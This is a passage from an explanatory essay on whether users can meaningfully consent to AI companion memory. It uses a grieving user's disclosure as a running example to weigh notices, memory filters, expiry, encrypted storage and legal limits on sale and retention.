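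The comparison works only if the new doctor has the old one's duties. A user who accepted the terms did so with a company that said it didn't sell personal information, and her agreement can't reasonably extend to a buyer that is free to sell it. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that people accept a privacy policy "long before anyone contemplates a sale". Saubestre thinks users should at least have to opt in before their data go to the buyer. The contract hardly relies on users' permission, since it requires a judge to order that no further permission is needed.

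A sale also passes on what users said about other people, which can include an acquaintance's sexual orientation, as Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center notes in the *Seoul Economic Daily*. That acquaintance would have no account to delete and no reason to read a bankruptcy notice.

Courts are different because they don't need anyone's consent. A judge can order disclosure even if the user and the company object, as judges have long done with diaries and letters, and no sign-up terms could prevent it. Warning Ruth about this would be more honest than treating it as something she agreed to. Yet in both the OpenAI and *Heppner* cases, the judges treated users' choice to share their words with a company as a reason to give those words less protection. Ruth confided in the companion because it seemed private, but doing so could weaken her claim to privacy in an American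 court.

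## Which designs and rules could make consent to memory real?

Ruth's companion could remember the miscarriage for a day and then delete the note unless she chose to keep it. Of the available designs, this would probably do the most to make her consent real, because she would be deciding about one specific note after the worst of the night had passed. It would do little about data sales, advertising or Tom. Those issues need rules that apply whatever she agrees to. Researchers have tested parts of this design, but mostly on small groups with invented scenarios, so it is still unclear how it would work for people in distress.

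### Showing people what the software saved

If a chatbot shows a notice when it saves something, the user learns about that one fact while she still remembers saying it. In *Jarvis* (2026), a design for a voice assistant, the assistant says it has saved a fact only after the software confirms the save. Even an accurate notice doesn't help someone who never looks at it. One of the disabled adults whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed said, "I don't really notice when AI does save stuff to memory."

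A readable list has the same weakness. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, gave 15 people a mock assistant with ordinary memory controls and asked them to imagine they didn't want it to keep something they had just told it. Only three found the memory page on their own. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation.

OpenAI also suggests that users check by asking ChatGPT what it remembers. When Jarin and colleagues asked that general question from their test accounts, ChatGPT revealed 31% of the invented facts, less than half as many as when they asked about one fact at a time. Claude revealed 6%, about a quarter of what it revealed in response to direct questions. A user who gets a short, harmless answer may conclude that the chatbot knows little about her.

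Jarin and colleagues want regulators to make companies disclose everything about a user that can influence a chatbot's later behaviour. This is better than requiring only a summary, which can leave things out, and auditors could check compliance by comparing what a company discloses with the chatbot's answers.

### Rewording a message before sending it

Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that works before ChatGPT's memory software has anything to save. A language model reads the user's message, predicts the memory ChatGPT would create from it, and suggests a more general wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

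The researchers tested the idea on three open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o first reworded the donated ChatGPT queries. The models then learned the task either from ten examples in their instructions or from fine-tuning (further training) on about 87. All the examples came from five users. Two of the researchers compared the predicted memories with real ones and found a close match for 84% of predictions made with the ten examples and 78% of those made after fine-tuning.

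The test of the rewordings was much smaller, covering about 36 queries.

| Result | Ten examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judged the rewording less tied to the user | 100% | 94% |
| The researchers judged it more private | 96% | 100% |
| The researchers judged the answer still useful | 91% | 87% |

GPT-4o was partly rating imitations of its own work, although the researchers' ratings were similar. More importantly, the researchers compared wordings but didn't check whether ChatGPT saved fewer memories. General wording doesn't always prevent inferences, since ChatGPT can guess a user's tastes from a neutral request.

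No users tried the tool, and Ruth is a poor candidate for it. Attribution Shield might reword her message as "How can couples talk about a miscarriage?", and the answer, though sensible, would not address what she had asked. The warning alone could still be useful, since it would show her the likely note before she pressed send. The tool also has to read every message, so it would ideally run on her own device, but models of the size it uses are too large for most phones.

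### When to ask

Mistral, a French AI company, leaves memory off in its assistant, Vibe, until the user turns it on. The company offers the feature in a pop-up at first login and says Vibe stores only what users explicitly state, not what it could infer. Users must therefore agree deliberately, but new users make this choice before they have anything to confide.

Claude has the opposite timing problem. The first time it declines to save a sensitive topic, it shows a notice in the chat that lets the user allow such topics to be saved. According to Anthropic, nothing the user said before making that choice is saved, which limits the damage of a hasty decision to allow it. But if Ruth had confided in Claude, she could have seen this notice at two in the morning, moments after describing her miscarriage.

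A consent request at that point may make her stop talking, or she may agree automatically to make the box go away. Nobody knows how often either would happen, and an experiment on people in crisis would be hard to justify. The reasonable course is to answer her first and ask for consent later.

Asking for permission later can itself be an unwanted reminder, as Guo and colleagues point out. They recommend one question that is easy to decline and doesn't reveal the content. A message on a locked phone that reads "Keep the note about your miscarriage?" could reveal the miscarriage to anyone in the room. "You have a note to review" would be enough, with the exact words shown inside the app.

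Treating the word "remember" as consent is also risky. If Ruth pastes in an email in which her sister tells her to remember a hospital appointment, she isn't asking the chatbot to remember it. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this" and then asked for help with an ordinary task, the share of test facts stored rose from 40% to 65% for Copilot and from 31% to 47% for Claude.

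### A memory filter with a 24-hour limit

Xu and colleagues designed a filter, FENCE, that protects disclosures without asking the user at the time. They first collected 179 incidents from 146 Americans who had told a chatbot something and later wanted it forgotten. Some had disclosed more than they intended while distressed, short of sleep or drunk. The researchers sorted the incidents into 15 categories, including health, money, loneliness, shame, negative self-image and traumatic events. Several of these fall outside the GDPR's list of special category data, so a filter based only on that list would miss much of what people regret sharing.

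All 15 categories start out protected, and users can deselect any of them. When a message matches a protected category, the software keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours unless the user chooses otherwise. She can extend the 24 hours to three days or a week, keep the conversation in the history but out of memory, or let the chatbot remember it normally.

The same 15 people tried FENCE and the ordinary controls. Twelve found FENCE's memory behaviour easier to understand and ten trusted it more, but it didn't significantly reduce mental effort. One participant recalled rambling to a chatbot late at night while "half awake", which is the situation the default is meant for. But the sessions lasted one hour, used fictional scenarios and didn't test whether people make different choices the next day.

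The filter also makes mistakes. On a test set of 1,300 messages, the small model used in the prototype found 82% of the category labels the researchers had assigned, and 68% of the labels it applied were correct. A larger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 94% of the assigned labels, and 66% of those it applied were correct. Ruth's message would probably match several categories, so missing one label might not matter. Protecting too much is the more serious problem. A participant whose chats ran for months thought it "not ideal" to exclude a whole conversation because of one part. If Ruth's companion kept all her messages in one continuous conversation, FENCE could delete everything she had told the companion, so a companion app would need to protect individual messages instead.

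### Separate choices and a companion without memory

Companies can already offer separate controls for recall, training and adverts, as ChatGPT does, although OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as chats when the training setting is on. Offering these choices without wearing people out is harder. One of Taheri's interviewees thought detailed controls would "probably be overwhelming", yet still wanted a way to make the assistant forget health symptoms. A fair compromise is to ask about recall when the user first wants it, and to leave training and personalised adverts off unless the user turns them on in the settings.

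Turning recall off should also stop the model from reading the note. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their Reconsider instruction doesn't block access, because the model still receives the entire history. Software that removes the note before the model receives the history would enforce the user's choice even if the model misjudged the situation.

People can refuse memory more freely if the companion still works well without it. If Ruth refuses, the company can give her the same model, voice and features, and taking those away would penalise her for refusing. The diary experiment by Sumida and colleagues suggests that a company loses little by keeping only a summary, but nobody in it used a companion with no memory.

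Many people seem willing to have their conversations recorded if they control the record. In the survey for *REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant meant to help people remember things and live independently, 92% were concerned about a system retaining their conversations, but 64% would accept a listening assistant that asked for consent. The survey measured what people said they would accept, which is weaker evidence than what they do.

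### Expiry, deletion and export

If memories expire, consent to keep them ends even when the user forgets to withdraw it. One of Taheri's interviewees wanted "categorized memory time limits", with a maximum of a year, and a "Dump my memory" button. *Jarvis* gives each personal fact a validity period. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) makes memories fade at different rates by category, but warns that its assumptions about how facts change may not hold across cultures.

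Letting a note fade doesn't delete it. If software halves the priority of Ruth's note every month, the note will have 1/64 of its original priority after six months. The companion would probably never mention it, but a thief or a court could still get every word. An expiry date protects her from them only if the software erases the note.

Anthropic has already built something close to this for organisations. If an employer sets a retention period for chats, Claude can also delete memory entries that nobody has updated within that period. Anthropic describes no equivalent timer for individual users, although a user who has disclosed a miscarriage is more likely to need one than a company that has mentioned a project deadline.

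Deletion also has to remove everything derived from the original. To search old conversations by meaning, software often turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. *REMORA* argues that leaving the embedding behind after a deletion undermines the reason users accepted the system, and its designers put all the data in one database partly to prevent this. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion over time, likewise recommends that expiry and deletion remove content from summaries and search stores.

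Backups are harder to deal with. A company keeps old copies of its database in case the current one fails, and restoring a copy could bring back the deleted note. The company can overwrite backups on a fixed schedule and repeat users' deletions after any restoration. Verifying this would take an inspector with access to the company's systems, because outsiders can't check it by questioning a chatbot.

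Being able to export memories makes it easier to leave a service. Claude includes memory entries in data exports and has an experimental feature for moving them to another service. If Ruth could take her companion's notes elsewhere, staying would be better evidence that she wanted to stay. But exporting only copies the notes, so if she moved them to another service, both companies would have a record of the miscarriage and of Tom until she deleted the original.

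### Storage that the company can't read

Keeping memory on Ruth's phone would leave the company with no store of notes to sell. But if the model runs on the company's server, the phone has to send the relevant note with her message. For example, the FENCE prototype used a local model to check each message for sensitive content but used Google's Gemini to write the reply. Complete privacy from the company requires a model that runs on the phone too, and such models are usually less capable. Anyone who can unlock the phone could also read the notes, and some people most need to hide them from their partner.

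Encryption can protect records on a server. Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, processes a message, writes a reply and then encrypts both. Proton says it can't decrypt saved chats, and its *Getting started with Lumo* says the company never trains models on them. Lumo 2.0 added memory, according to 9to5Mac's *Proton launches Lumo 2.0 with image generation, memory, private web search, more*, so an assistant can have memory and still offer this kind of privacy. However, Proton's servers still handle readable text while they produce a reply, and a dishonest employee or a court order to record new messages might expose that text.

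Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The user's device encrypts the message, and the server decrypts it only inside an area of the hardware that the server's operator can't read. The model writes its reply there, and the server encrypts the reply before sending it back. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor to support this, and that the server's main processor needs similar protection because it also handles readable text.

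Confer, a chatbot from Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, uses this method. According to heise online's *Confer*, its encryption keys stay on the user's device. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot* notes that people with the expertise can check the server's code. Users still have to trust the chip maker and whoever checks the code. Price is another drawback. A Privacy Guides forum thread, *Confer*, describes a free plan with five active chats and 20 messages a day, and someone having a bad night could use up those messages in an hour. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes similar technology for AI features in WhatsApp and says that using those features must be optional.

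If Character.AI had stored chats so that only users held the keys, its buyer would have received records it couldn't read. The company would also have lost the ability to review conversations for danger, which is the strongest objection to this kind of storage. Software inside the protected area could still recognise a suicidal message and offer a crisis line, but staff couldn't examine the cases it missed. After a death, a family might be unable to recover the logs they needed to sue. But some people, like the Elon respondent who hides suicidal thoughts from a therapist, may confide only where nobody is watching. It would be reasonable to offer adults storage that the company can't read, with built-in crisis help, even though this will sometimes prevent an intervention that might have worked.

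None of these methods controls what the companion does with a memory. An encrypted note can still skew advice or prompt further disclosures. The short instruction tested by Kaneko and colleagues addresses those problems better.

### Rules that don't rest on consent

A company can abandon any of these designs when it changes owner or needs money, but a law would also bind the next owner. The main legal options differ in how much Ruth would have to do.

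| Rule | What Ruth has to do | Does it protect Tom? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to each use | Understand every request and answer it | No | People agree without reading |
| Ban on sale or advertising use | Nothing | Yes, if it covers the whole conversation | It overrides people who would accept the use |
| Limit on retention | Nothing, unless she wants longer | Yes, once the company deletes the record | Companions forget things people value |
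| Duty of loyalty or confidentiality | Nothing, though she may have to sue | Only if the duty extends to him | Courts have to work out what it requires |

Utah's ban on selling what people tell therapy chatbots shows that a legislature can write the second rule in fairly plain terms. The ban dates only from 2025, so there is little evidence of its effects. A ban suits uses that almost nobody would choose for an intimate conversation and that users can't monitor. Companies will object that it reduces revenue and raises prices. The lost advertising revenue should be modest if they can still show adverts unrelated to what people confided.

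Retention limits reduce how much data can be stolen, obtained by court order or sold. If someone writes the same amount every day for five years, a company that keeps transcripts for five years will then hold about 61 times as much of that person's conversation as one that keeps them for 30 days. A thief who breaks in would get correspondingly more. The GDPR already forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, but a company can argue that an AI companion's memories are always necessary. A fixed limit in days would be easier to enforce.

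A fixed limit that users couldn't extend would be paternalistic, since some people want a companion that remembers them for years. The law could instead make deletion the default and let people renew particular notes. Ruth's consent would then decide what the companion remembers, because she can see the results and change her mind. The bans would cover sale and advertising, whose results she can't see or reverse. A duty of loyalty would still be useful for conduct that legislators hadn't thought to ban, such as timing messages to reach people when they are loneliest.

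### Ruth's night under two designs

Suppose first that Ruth uses a companion app that keeps everything. She accepted its terms months ago, with memory and training on by default. At two in the morning she tells it about the miscarriage, the depression and Tom. The app stores the transcript and writes three notes, including one that calls Tom emotionally distant. The next evening it asks how she is, and she is glad it did. In April she deletes the conversation, but the notes remain, and in May the app brings up the miscarriage while helping her choose a present for a baby shower. A year later the company sells its records, and Ruth has formally agreed to all of this by accepting the terms.

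Now suppose she uses an app with a one-day memory. A setup screen explains that the companion will remember health and distressing subjects for 24 hours so it can follow up, then forget them unless she decides otherwise. She ticks a box to give the company explicit consent for that period. Training and personalised adverts are off, and the law forbids selling her conversations.

The app doesn't interrupt her with a box at two in the morning. The companion replies, and the next evening it asks how she is, because the temporary note still exists. FENCE would prevent this follow-up in a new conversation, because it immediately excludes protected chats from memory. After they have talked, the app tells her she has a note to review. She keeps the line about the miscarriage for three months and deletes the one about Tom. If she had ignored the message, the software would have erased both lines,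 along with that part of the transcript and any embeddings.

The one-day app also has drawbacks. If the baby had been due in September, Ruth might have wanted the companion to remember the date, but the note would be gone by then. Grief and depression last much longer than a day, so she may be no calmer the next evening than she was at two in the morning. The app could let her postpone the decision by a week with one tap. If she does nothing, the app should still delete the note, because she can tell the companion about the miscarriage again but can't take back a record that someone else has already read.
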